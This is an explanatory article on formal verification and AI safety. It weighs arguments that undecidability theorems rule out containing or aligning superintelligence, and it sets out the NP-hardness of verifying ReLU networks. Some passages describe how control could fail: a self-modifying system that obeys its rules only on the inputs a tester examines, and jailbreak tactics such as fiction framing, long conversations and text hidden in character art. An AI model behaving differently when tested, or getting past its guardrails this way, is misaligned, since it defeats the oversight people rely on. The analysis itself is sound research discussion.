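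Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend that effort listing the threats directly and asking why each would or wouldn't occur. His main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should carry proofs of safety. He takes this to mean proving that a given sequence is harmless to humans, which he thinks would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

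Andrew Dickson makes a similar case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the software of the Perseverance Mars lander as an example. Engineers proved that the program was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson expects guarantees for AI systems to be limited in the same way, covering only simplified models of the world. He concludes that nobody should expect drones that provably never hurt anyone or chatbots that provably never misinform.

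Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly argues that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 49, and that prediction may be all the proof needs. The model has to allow for everything that could really happen, and it may also allow for things that couldn't. She would pair the model with a monitor that compares its predictions with observations and switches to a cautious backup controller when they diverge.

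Ammann applies the same idea to DNA. To guarantee that a virus can't infect humans, one would check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This wouldn't require simulating a whole body, but she accepts that it is beyond present abilities. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. It would miss other dangers, such as sequences that code for toxins, so even a successful proof wouldn't show that the DNA is harmless.

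Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic test of which DNA sequences are safe. Instead, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and a proof would show that the synthesis machine cannot make any others. This replaces a vague requirement with "never synthesise an unlisted sequence", which is an ordinary safety property that a monitor can enforce. The board would still need biology and judgement to decide what belongs on the list.

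Dickson also describes the proponents as promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé responds that a specification can include probabilities, so that the proof would bound the chance of a harmful outcome. This is a weaker claim to prove, but it still requires a world model to supply the probabilities.

The disagreement is then about which parts of the world people can model with errors only on the safe side. Ammann thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. A reader of her post asked how anyone would specify that an AI system does not exploit human psychology. Part of her answer is to avoid needing that specification by accepting only solutions that come with a proof that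 they are correct and unique. The system could then only give that answer or none, which leaves it almost no room to influence anyone. But few tasks have a single provably correct answer, and the reader asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify.

Another critical comment calls the idea of useful models of this kind "risible" and adds that monitoring would be pointless if a guarantee really existed. Monitoring is still needed because the proof holds only if the model fits reality, and the monitor tests whether it still does. The doubt about useful models is harder to answer, because a model that allows for too much can't certify anything. So far the proponents have offered only sketches for hard physical and biological cases, and the strongest existing proofs of this kind concern software.

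Honesty is also hard to formalise, because a false statement is dishonest only if the speaker believes otherwise. A formal definition would have to identify what an AI system believes, and two systems with identical outputs might have different beliefs. A narrower rule, such as "never report a figure that differs from the one in the database", is easy to formalise, but a system could obey it and still mislead people through its choice of figures. Alpern and Schneider noted the general difficulty with their own definitions, remarking that one can't hope to prove a formal definition correct when "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts.

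In the table below, "confirmable" means that one procedure works for all programs in a general-purpose language. A "no" in the last column doesn't prevent a proof that a particular program complies.

| Requirement | Precise statement? | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opens the safe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doesn't open the safe in its first 1,000 steps on a given input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
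| Eventually answers one given request | Yes | No | Yes |
| Eventually answers every request | Yes | No | No |
| Publishes the same complete report whatever the secret | Yes | No | No |
| Never publishes different values at the same position for different secrets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does not harm people | None agreed | Undefined | Undefined |
| Is honest | None agreed | Undefined | Undefined |

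## Do these theorems show that advanced AI cannot be contained or aligned?

Several researchers have used the halting problem, Rice's theorem or Gödel's theorem to argue that people cannot contain or align advanced AI. To judge these arguments, we need to separate three claims.

| Claim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No universal checker | No algorithm gives the right verdict on every program | No algorithm decides, for all programs, whether they ever open the safe |
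| No proof for this system | Nobody has proved that one particular system is safe | The Goldbach program |
| Unsafe | One particular system will do what the rule forbids | A program whose only instruction opens the safe |

None of these claims follows from the one above it. No universal checker exists, but the "hello" program is provably safe. Nobody has proved the Goldbach program safe, but it almost certainly is, because mathematicians have good reasons to believe the conjecture. Rice's theorem establishes only that no universal checker exists. An argument that nobody can align advanced AI needs a further premise about advanced systems in particular.

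### The harming problem

The best-known argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, which appeared in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. The paper imagines that people have isolated one successfully and must decide whether running it in the outside world would harm anyone. The argument runs as follows:

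1. Containing a superintelligence means stopping it whenever running it would harm humans, and letting it run otherwise.
2. This requires an algorithm that decides, for the superintelligence's program R and a description D of the world, whether running R on D would harm humans.
3. No algorithm decides this for all programs and inputs.
4. A superintelligence can run any program on any input, so no restriction to easier cases is available.
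5. Therefore no algorithm can contain a superintelligence.

The proof of step 3 uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then calls HarmHumans, a procedure that harms people and finishes in finite time. T can't hurt anyone by itself because it only writes on its own tape, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I. This is the same reduction as in the program that solves a puzzle and then opens the safe. Pérez-Acle lists this reduction among the classical ingredients of the subject.

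The new premise is step 4. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence's program and its input are arbitrarily complex, so the program must be able to simulate any Turing machine. They also assume that its language includes HarmHumans. They reject restricting the system to programs that engineers can verify, because they expect people to want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and they think such problems require a general-purpose language and the state of the world as input.

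In 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* on its website. The reply accepts the proof but rejects the conclusion. CSER argues that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers need to verify particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. CSER also argues that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people choose which ones to carry out, for reasons that others can often understand.

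Limiting the question to one particular program doesn't always avoid undecidability. The Python interpreter is a particular program with public source code, but no algorithm can decide, for every script it might be given, whether it will delete a file. A superintelligence that ran whatever program it was given would be just as hard to check. CSER's reply therefore relies on the claim that engineers can avoid building such a system. This is possible, but practice has moved the other way, since developers now routinely let AI agents write and run their own code.

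But even an agent that runs arbitrary code can cause harm only by acting on the world, so a monitor like the one that guards the safe could block HaltHarm's call to HarmHumans without predicting whether T halts. Isolating the system forever would also prevent the harm. This doesn't count as containment in step 1, which requires letting harmless programs run, and Alfonseca and colleagues point out that total isolation would sacrifice the benefits of the technology. The theorem therefore rules out a method that stops all harmful programs and no others, but not one that prevents harm and also blocks some harmless programs.

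In practice, no single instruction corresponds to HarmHumans. A system that only answers questions could persuade someone to do something dangerous, and Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky on this possibility. The difficulty of specifying harm is a serious obstacle to monitoring, and it would remain even if halting were decidable.

The remaining argument applies well to agents that run code. Franco and Gershenson consider a guardrail that sits between a language model and a computer and decides which programs may run. They show that no algorithm can block exactly the programs that have a given dangerous behaviour. They also show that no finite blacklist can block all of these programs, because anyone can make endless variants of a dangerous program by adding instructions that do nothing. A finite list of permitted programs can exclude every dangerous program,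 but it will also exclude many useful ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, and conclude that these will at best have an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. A sound verifier's only errors are rejections of safe machines, so a positive error rate doesn't have to mean that some harmful machines get through.

They also compare containment to identifying busy beavers, the Turing machines that write the most symbols before halting among those with the same number of states. When they wrote, about 40 five-state machines had resisted analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished analysing the five-state machines and checked its proof with the proof assistant Coq. The five-state case was therefore solved even though no algorithm solves the problem for every number of states.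 The six-state case remains unsolved, which shows how quickly the difficulty can grow.

### Alignment when the specification is perfect

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes a judge, a program that can always determine whether any given output is acceptable for any given input. This assumption sets aside the problem of specifying what people want. The paper's "inner alignment" problem is whether a given model's outputs satisfy the judge on every input. *Scientific Reports* published a version in 2025.

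To show that no verifier V can decide this for every model, Melo and colleagues describe a model that contains V's code, runs it on itself and then makes the verdict wrong, as the program G did to the halting checker. They say they are restating established theorems for AI.

They conclude that engineers should build alignment into a system from the start instead of trying to check an arbitrary system afterwards. For a model that always halts, they propose running the judge on each output before release and replacing any output it rejects with one it accepts. Every released output then passes the judge without anyone having to verify the model. They also propose designs that guarantee halting.

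This conclusion follows from their premises, but most of the difficulty is in building the judge. If people had a program that could recognise acceptable outputs in every situation, they could align a system by running that program on its outputs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that putting the model in a loop can break the guarantee, since the judge evaluates only one output at a time. An agent could cause harm through a series of outputs that are each acceptable.

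They also argue that considering only real computers doesn't help much, because checking one would require a much bigger computer, which would need a still bigger one to check it. This is too pessimistic. Listing every possible state of a computer does take enormous resources, but a proof can be much shorter than the list, as it was for the toy driving controller. The self-checking model also needs enough memory to hold and run the verifier, so a small network can't use this trick.

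### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, argue that no AI system can have all three properties in their title. The peer-reviewed Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC) accepted the paper for 2026. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
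- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Suppose a system A is used to judge whether programs always halt. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A outputs that the program always halts, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops immediately.

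If A answered "always halts", it would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives this answer. The program therefore halts. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that the program halts, but A can't give that answer, so A lacks human-level reasoning. This short version assumes that A always finishes and doesn't use randomness. The full proof removes both assumptions by having the program examine a transcript of A's run.

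The paper describes its proof as a restatement of Gödel's. It adds a definition of trust, and much of the result depends on that definition. People can prove that the program halts only by assuming that A is accurate, and if that assumption is wrong, their proof may be wrong too. A could also conclude that, if A is accurate, the program halts, but it can't answer "always halts" without making that answer false.

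The result also depends heavily on the definition of human-level reasoning, which a system violates by failing on a single problem that a human can solve. Humans would fail by the same standard. Imagine a program that asks Alice whether it will halt and then does the opposite of what she predicts. Alice can't answer correctly, but Bob, who trusts her never to be wrong, can work out that she will decline to answer and that the program will stop. Bob can solve a problem that Alice can't, so by this definition Alice doesn't have human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior, unlike John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds can do things no machine can.

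Weakening the definitions doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a system A always finishes, and any probability it gives must be within 0.25 of the true one. Then there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but A always abstains on it. Part of the problem also remains when programs have a time limit. For any limit T, there is a program with a short proof that it doesn't halt within T steps, but an accurate A needs almost T steps to reach that answer.

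The result also covers checks for harmful behaviour, provided that the checker always finishes and doesn't itself behave harmfully. An accurate checker never has to approve a harmful program, but it will fail to approve some harmless program that its users can prove harmless, so the limit is on completeness. Training the checker to recognise that program produces a new system, and the same construction gives another program that the new system can't approve. A system could fail the definition of human-level reasoning while outperforming people on every problem they care about.

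### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita argues in a preprint that nobody can verify artificial general intelligence (AGI), whether or not it modifies itself. For a fixed system, the argument combines three classical theorems, including Rice's and Gödel's. Neither of these two shows that people can't settle whether a particular system is safe.

The third is Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, which shows that no algorithm can list all the first-order statements (those built from "for every object", "there is an object" and the given relations) that hold in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them. Gumbau Mezquita uses the theorem to argue against Melo and colleagues' proposal to restrict AI systems to finite computations that always halt. An algorithm can check any one fixed finite hardware configuration, though this may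 take a great deal of computation, but no algorithm can confirm every safety statement that holds across all finite configurations.

This obstacle arises only when the configurations' size has no limit. If a developer sets a maximum size, only finitely many configurations remain, and an algorithm can in principle check them all. Even without a limit, particular statements can have proofs that cover every size. For example, the earlier proof that the purchasing agent never overspends holds however much memory the computer has.

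Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each system's code into its successor's code. The rule must treat systems that compute the same function alike, and it must make at least one safe system unsafe. A program that never halts on any input must count as unsafe, and so must its successor. Under these conditions, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether it and its successor have the same safety status.

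Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that, even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be safe. This doesn't follow, and the preprint's own example is a counterexample. There, "safe" means halting on every input, and every successor runs forever on all inputs except possibly 0. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct. The undecidable question is whether the original system was safe, which Gumbau Mezquita assumes we know.

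The conclusion does hold for other rules. Suppose the successor handles input n by first running the original system on inputs 0 to n. If any of the outputs is 7, the successor runs forever, and otherwise it gives the original's output for n. If the original always halts, the successor halts on every input if and only if the original never outputs 7. An earlier example showed that no algorithm can decide whether a program ever outputs 7, even among programs that always halt. So for some forms of self-modification, no general method can predict whether safety will survive.

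For other forms of self-modification, the prediction is easy. If each successor just adds 1 to its predecessor's output, the system never stops changing, and every version halts on all inputs if the first one does. Gumbau Mezquita claims that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can have lasting certificates of safety. But this claim relies on treating unrestricted self-modification as part of what makes a system general. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a designer can avoid the theorem by allowing only certain modifications, though this somewhat limits the system's ability to improve itself.

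It also argues that a second AGI can't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to check an AGI would have to be an AGI too, and would need its own supervisor. But a small, fixed program can do the checking without understanding everything the system could do, if the system supplies a proof that its next version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach, called proof-carrying code, and objects that it blocks safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Sound but incomplete verifiers usually have this limitation, and the approach still ends the regress of supervisors for any system that can produce the proofs.

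Gumbau Mezquita adds that self-modification can defeat any test that examines a finite set of inputs at each stage. The system follows the rule on exactly the inputs the tester will examine and violates it on all others. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed set of tests, but the argument doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the code.

### The trilemma

Agarwal argues in another preprint without a named venue that no verifier of alignment can be sound, complete and tractable, where tractable means running in polynomial time. The argument has two parts:

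- A sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. For ReLU networks this follows from the NP-completeness of verification, if P differs from NP, and for systems that can carry out any computation it follows from Rice's theorem.
- A sound and tractable verifier can't be complete, because it has time to try only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system can agree on all of them.

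Agarwal describes the ingredients as well established but claims that their combination, a proof that the two barriers are independent, and an account of which partial guarantees are achievable are new. However, the result that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable already establishes the trilemma, since it means no verifier can have all three properties. The result about finite queries would matter only if the other barrier disappeared, for example if P turned out to equal NP.

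Agarwal claims that the query barrier would survive even if P equals NP. As with the single-threshold classifier, this holds only if the verifier can't read the system, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time algorithm that reads a ReLU network's weights can decide whether any allowed input violates a linear specification. The two barriers are therefore not independent for verifiers that can read the system.

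In an experiment in the preprint, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. A fast, sound method that bounds each unit separately certified boxes covering up to 49 per cent of this region, but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64 per cent or more. This gap comes from the looseness of the fast method, although Agarwal presents it as the gap that the query argument guarantees. A computer can check the whole region exactly and almost immediately. The 32 units divide the plane of possible inputs with at most 32 straight lines, which create at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and only the corners need checking.

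The preprint's practical advice doesn't depend on this argument. Agarwal recommends that every safety claim state which of the three properties it gives up, what the guarantee covers and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. That figure describes results on a particular set of test prompts and gives no bound on behaviour on other prompts.

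### Guardrails and Gödel's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that any finite set of guardrails for a language model has some prompt that gets past it. The argument appeared in the peer-reviewed *IEEE Security & Privacy*, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

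Vassilev's proof uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. For any sound proof checker, some true statements of the form "no program shorter than this outputs that text" have no proof that the checker accepts. Vassilev applies this to prompts that violate a policy, but these statements are about the lengths of programs, not whether a prompt violates the policy. The theorem would still hold if a guardrail blocked every prompt, so it doesn't support the claim that every set of guardrails fails.

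The claim may still be right about the guardrails that companies use. The proof gives attackers no method for finding prompts that get past them, but Vassilev points out that people can disguise a harmful request as fiction, spread it over a long conversation or hide a word in a picture made of characters. He also cites work in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. This evidence about existing systems supports his advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

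### Is control unattainable?

*The Alignment Trap* (2025), a preprint, goes further and argues that no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical". It defines AI by its use in domains where nobody can enumerate the cases, and argues that safety guarantees require such an enumeration. The conclusion follows almost directly from this definition and this requirement, but the toy controller is again a counterexample to the requirement, because its proof covers infinitely many cases without listing them.

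The preprint also argues that safe policies are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible policies. Even if this is true, it would prevent alignment only if developers chose policies at random. Correct sorting programs are also a tiny fraction of all programs, but programmers write them routinely.

Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy collected many such arguments in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a 2023 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, they observed that many of the proofs share the same diagonal construction, which builds an object to disagree with whatever a proposed method predicts. G is the simplest example, and Melo and colleagues' self-checking model and Panigrahy and Sharan's program are closely related. The number of these results adds little to the case against control, because many of them are versions of one theorem about universal checkers.

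Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has long held that people can't keep control of AI far more capable than themselves. In a 2012 paper that Alfonseca and colleagues quote, he wrote that an AI should never leave its "box". The undecidability theorems don't establish that such control is impossible. They would support his view if every sufficiently capable system had to run arbitrary programs with unrestricted access to the world, or modify itself without restriction. Alfonseca and colleagues assume something like this, as does Gumbau Mezquita, but none of the theorems proves it.

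A more modest argument for caution is that nobody has proved any of today's most capable AI systems safe, and their developers did not design them to make such a proof possible. If an error could be catastrophic, this may be reason enough to keep a system confined until someone can offer better evidence. Better verification methods or more easily verified designs could weaken this argument, whereas no advance in engineering will produce a universal checker. CSER also warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when their behaviour is predictable in principle.

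## Why is checking a simple neural network already NP-hard?

The impossibility arguments about advanced AI mostly concern systems that can run any program. A feed-forward ReLU network can't, because it passes numbers from its inputs to its outputs once, without looping. Its reachability problem is decidable, but the time needed to solve it can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### Finitely many cases

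Rice's theorem can still apply to a program that always stops. The earlier program that outputs 7 if a machine halts within n steps always stops, but it does more work for larger n, so its output can change at any n. A network, by contrast, does the same amount of work on every input. The toy driving controller computes two maximums and a subtraction whether the obstacle is 3 metres or 3 million metres away.

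Each ReLU unit can also behave in only two ways. If its weighted sum is positive, the unit is active and passes the sum on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. An activation pattern is a choice of active or inactive for every unit. Once we fix the pattern, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The conditions for an input to produce that pattern are linear inequalities, and so are the usual specifications. Checking whether any input satisfies them all is a linear programme, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

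The faulty version of the controller shows how this works. It computes

f(d, v) = max(0, d − 2v) − max(0, 18 − d)

and must never output more than zero when d lies between 0 and 10 and v between 0 and 30. The right-hand unit is active for all these inputs, because 18 − d is at least 8. Only the left-hand unit is undecided, which leaves two cases:

- If it is active, the output is (d − 2v) − (18 − d) = 2d − 2v − 18. The largest value is 2, at d = 10 and v = 0.
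- If it is inactive, the output is d − 18, which is at most −8.

The active case contains a violation, and solving the linear programme reveals it without any testing. If 18 is replaced with 20, the largest values are 0 and −10, so the controller is correct.

The same method works for every ReLU network, because finitely many units have finitely many activation patterns. Bollig translates networks into formulas about real numbers, which can also express requirements that mix "for every" and "there is", such as "for every output, there is an input that produces it".

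A network with n undecided units can have up to 2ⁿ cases to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm for verifying ReLU networks and tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLU units, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns. A computer that solved a billion linear programmes a second would need more than 10⁷³ years to check them all. The algorithm still proved several properties of these networks, because it did not have to split most of the units into separate cases.

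At most 2ⁿ patterns can occur, and many of them may match no input. In Agarwal's 32-unit network, at most 529 of about 4 billion patterns occur. The number of patterns that occur can grow exponentially when a network has many inputs or many layers.

### A short proof that a network is faulty

In the reachability problem, a "yes" answer means that the network is faulty, and membership in NP requires a short proof of this. The bad input itself is such a proof, because anyone can run it through the network and check the output. Katz and colleagues used this argument to show that the problem is in NP.

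Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out a gap in Katz and colleagues' argument that the problem is in NP. The argument uses a bad input as the proof that a network is faulty, and the length of that proof must be at most polynomial in the size of the network and its specification. But inputs are real numbers, which can have any number of digits, and Katz and colleagues did not explain why a faulty network must have a bad input that is short enough.

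Sälzer and Lange closed the gap by using the activation pattern as the proof, which needs only one bit per unit. To check it, one solves the linear programme for that pattern. If the network has a bad input, the linear programme for the pattern that input produces has a solution; otherwise, no pattern's linear programme has one.

The original argument could also be repaired. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses the standard result that if a linear programme with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length. A faulty network therefore always has a bad input short enough to serve as proof of the fault.

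Their argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units whose state is unknown, since the rest is easy once the right pattern of states is known. If that number stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. With 20 such units, for instance, there are about a million linear programmes to solve.

### Turning a logic formula into a network

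The proof that verification is NP-hard is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula made of clauses. Each clause joins three items with "or", and each item is a variable or its negation. An example is

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)

The formula is true if every clause is true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ ways to set them, and 3-SAT is NP-complete.

The network has one input for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not x₂" becomes 1 − x₂. The example clause becomes

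c = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

This clause is false only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. The expression in brackets is then 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 1, so c = 0. If instead x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, all three items are true. The expression in brackets is then 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2, so the ReLU unit outputs 0 and c = 1.

The ReLU unit gives every true clause a score of 1 and every false clause a score of 0. Without it, a clause with three true literals would score 3 and could make up for two false clauses. The network adds the scores of all m clauses to get a total y, and y = m exactly when the whole formula is true.

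This works as long as every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts the numbers in between. Consider the formula that contains all eight clauses one can make from x₁, x₂ and x₃ by negating some, all or none of them. Every assignment makes one of the eight false, so the formula has no solution. But if we set all three inputs to ½, every item is worth ½ and every clause adds up to 1½. The bracket is then −½, so every clause scores 1 and y = 8, the total that was supposed to mean the formula has a solution.

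An input specification can't rule out such values directly. Linear inequalities can keep an input between 0 and 1, but if they allow both ends they also allow everything between them. The network has to do the work, and Sälzer and Lange give each input an extra output for this purpose:

b(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between x and ½, so b(x) is zero only when that distance is ½, at x = 0 and x = 1. At x = ½, b(x) is −½, and at x = 0.9 it is −0.1.

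The forbidden set consists of the outputs where y = m and b = 0 for each input variable. The network can reach this set exactly when the formula has a solution. If the formula has a solution, feeding it to the network produces a forbidden output. Conversely, any input that produces a forbidden output consists of zeros and ones and makes every clause true, so it is a solution.

Building the network takes little time because it needs only two ReLU units for each variable and one for each clause. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 600 units. A polynomial-time verifier for ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP in polynomial time, so no such verifier exists unless P equals NP.

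### The flaw in the first proof

Katz and colleagues had already devised the clause construction in 2017, but they used a different device to keep inputs near 0 and 1. They chose a very small number ε, computed

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that this allows only inputs within ε of 0 or 1. But for x = ½ both terms are zero, and zero lies in the permitted range. As Sälzer and Lange showed, every x between 0 and 1 passes the test, so it excludes nothing. The eight-clause formula exposes the error, since with all inputs at ½ it meets all of the conditions that Katz and colleagues set, although it has no solution.

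Wenjie Ruan and colleagues published another hardness proof in 2018, but according to Sälzer and Lange it had similar trouble representing true and false as real numbers. Katz and colleagues repaired their own proof in an extended version of their article in 2021, though Sälzer and Lange note that this version still didn't show that bad inputs can be short. Nobody seems to have doubted the theorem in the meantime, and Sälzer and Lange say there was no reason to.

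### Hardness in very small designs

One might hope that hardness depends on some unusual feature of these networks, and that a simpler design would avoid it. The network above is already simple. It has a single hidden layer, because each clause unit can compute its bracket directly from the inputs. It does have n + 1 outputs, and Sälzer and Lange reduced these to one by combining everything into

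y = (sum over all variables of ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½)) − (sum over all clauses of ReLU(1 − number of true items))

with every input between 0 and 1. Here "number of true items" means the sum of the three items, which may be a fraction. The sum over variables is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The sum over clauses is zero only if every clause is true. So y can reach n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution.

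For 100 variables, the resulting specification requires the output to stay below 50 whenever the inputs lie between 0 and 1. This is an ordinary specification in the same form as the toy controller's requirement, with a range for each input and a threshold for the output.

Restricting the weights doesn't help either. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard when every weight and constant in the network is either zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number. Rounding all the weights to −1, 0 and 1 therefore still leaves a class of networks with no polynomial-time verifier, unless P equals NP. The networks in their proof have eight layers and use both ReLU units and units that output their sum unchanged. Each of the latter can be replaced with two ReLU units, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), but this introduces weights of the opposite sign.

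*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) later proved that checking is NP-complete for still narrower networks, those with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four units in each layer.

Sälzer and Lange conclude that researchers are unlikely to find a practically useful class of networks that is always easy to verify. Their results support this for classes defined by a network's shape or the values of its weights. But the hard networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, and a network of the same size trained to recognise road signs may be far easier to check.

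### Proving that no bad input exists

People who verify a network usually want to show that no allowed input leads to a forbidden output. Deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete, so deciding that none exists is coNP-complete, as Sälzer and Lange note. Complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN solve this second problem, according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026).

*Hyperlyve* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the stability of control systems. To prove that a controller brings a machine to rest at a target, engineers look for a function that is zero at the target, positive in every other state, and decreasing as the machine moves. The function can be a ReLU network. A single state other than the target where the network's value is zero or negative disproves that it is positive, and deciding whether it is positive throughout a region, except at the target, is coNP-complete.

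A proof that a network has no bad input must cover every case. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form of such a proof as a tree. Each branching splits a case in two, for example by whether some unit is active, and each leaf holds a certificate that its case contains no violation.

For the correct controller, f(d, v) = max(0, d − 2v) − max(0, 20 − d), two cases are enough to rule out a violation. If the left-hand unit is active, a violation requires 2d − 2v − 20 > 0, so d − v must exceed 10. But d ≤ 10 and v ≥ 0, which together give d − v ≤ 10. If the unit is inactive, a violation requires d > 20, which the limit on d excludes. The certificate for each case is a list of constraints, with a multiplier for each, that add up to a contradiction. Such a list exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, and it is never very long.

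*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the tree Marabou produces could grow exponentially with the number of units, and that storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

A different proof can sometimes avoid the splits. The algebra that first proved the controller correct needed none, because it bounded each unit over the whole region and subtracted. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* gives a similar example, in which two facts learned about individual units reduce the tree to a single node.

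Even with clever methods, though, some correct networks probably have no short proof of correctness. A proof that the one-output network for a formula never reaches n/2 is also a proof that the formula has no solution. If every correct network had a short proof of correctness, in any format that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect that the two differ, although nobody has proved it.

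## How does the difficulty change with the network, its arithmetic and the question asked?

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a bad input is NP-complete when the network can have any number of inputs and layers and the arithmetic is exact. For other networks, kinds of arithmetic or questions, the problem ranges from solvable in polynomial time to not known to be decidable.

### Few inputs

The proof of NP-hardness turns a formula with 100 variables into a network with 100 inputs. A controller that reads a few sensors has far fewer inputs, so it might be easier to check.

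Agarwal's two-input network, for example, had only a few hundred pieces to check. With d inputs, n units in one hidden layer produce at most about nᵈ pieces. Each further hidden layer can cut every piece into about nᵈ smaller ones, so h hidden layers give at most about nʰᵈ pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that lists these pieces layer by layer and solves linear programmes on each. Its running time is polynomial in the number of units if the numbers of inputs and layers stay fixed. James Ferlez and Yasser Shoukry had shown in 2020 that networks with one hidden layer can be verified in polynomial time when everything except the number of units stays fixed.

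A running time of nᵈ is polynomial for any fixed d, but it quickly becomes impractical as d grows because d is in the exponent. With 1,000 units in one hidden layer and 10 inputs, nᵈ is 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion pieces a second would need about 30 trillion years. An algorithm that took 2ᵈ × n³ steps, which is also polynomial for fixed d but keeps d out of the exponent of n, would finish in about 17 minutes at the same speed.

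Parameterized complexity studies how a problem's difficulty depends on a parameter d as well as on its size N. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) × Nᶜ, where f can grow arbitrarily fast and c doesn't depend on d. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on include problems that probably have no such algorithm. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in W[1], so a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. Most theorists expect that none exists.

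Froese and colleagues proved that checking a network with one hidden layer is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of inputs. Their reduction starts from a problem about graphs whose points each have one of k colours. The problem is to decide whether we can choose one point of each colour so that every two chosen points are joined by a line.

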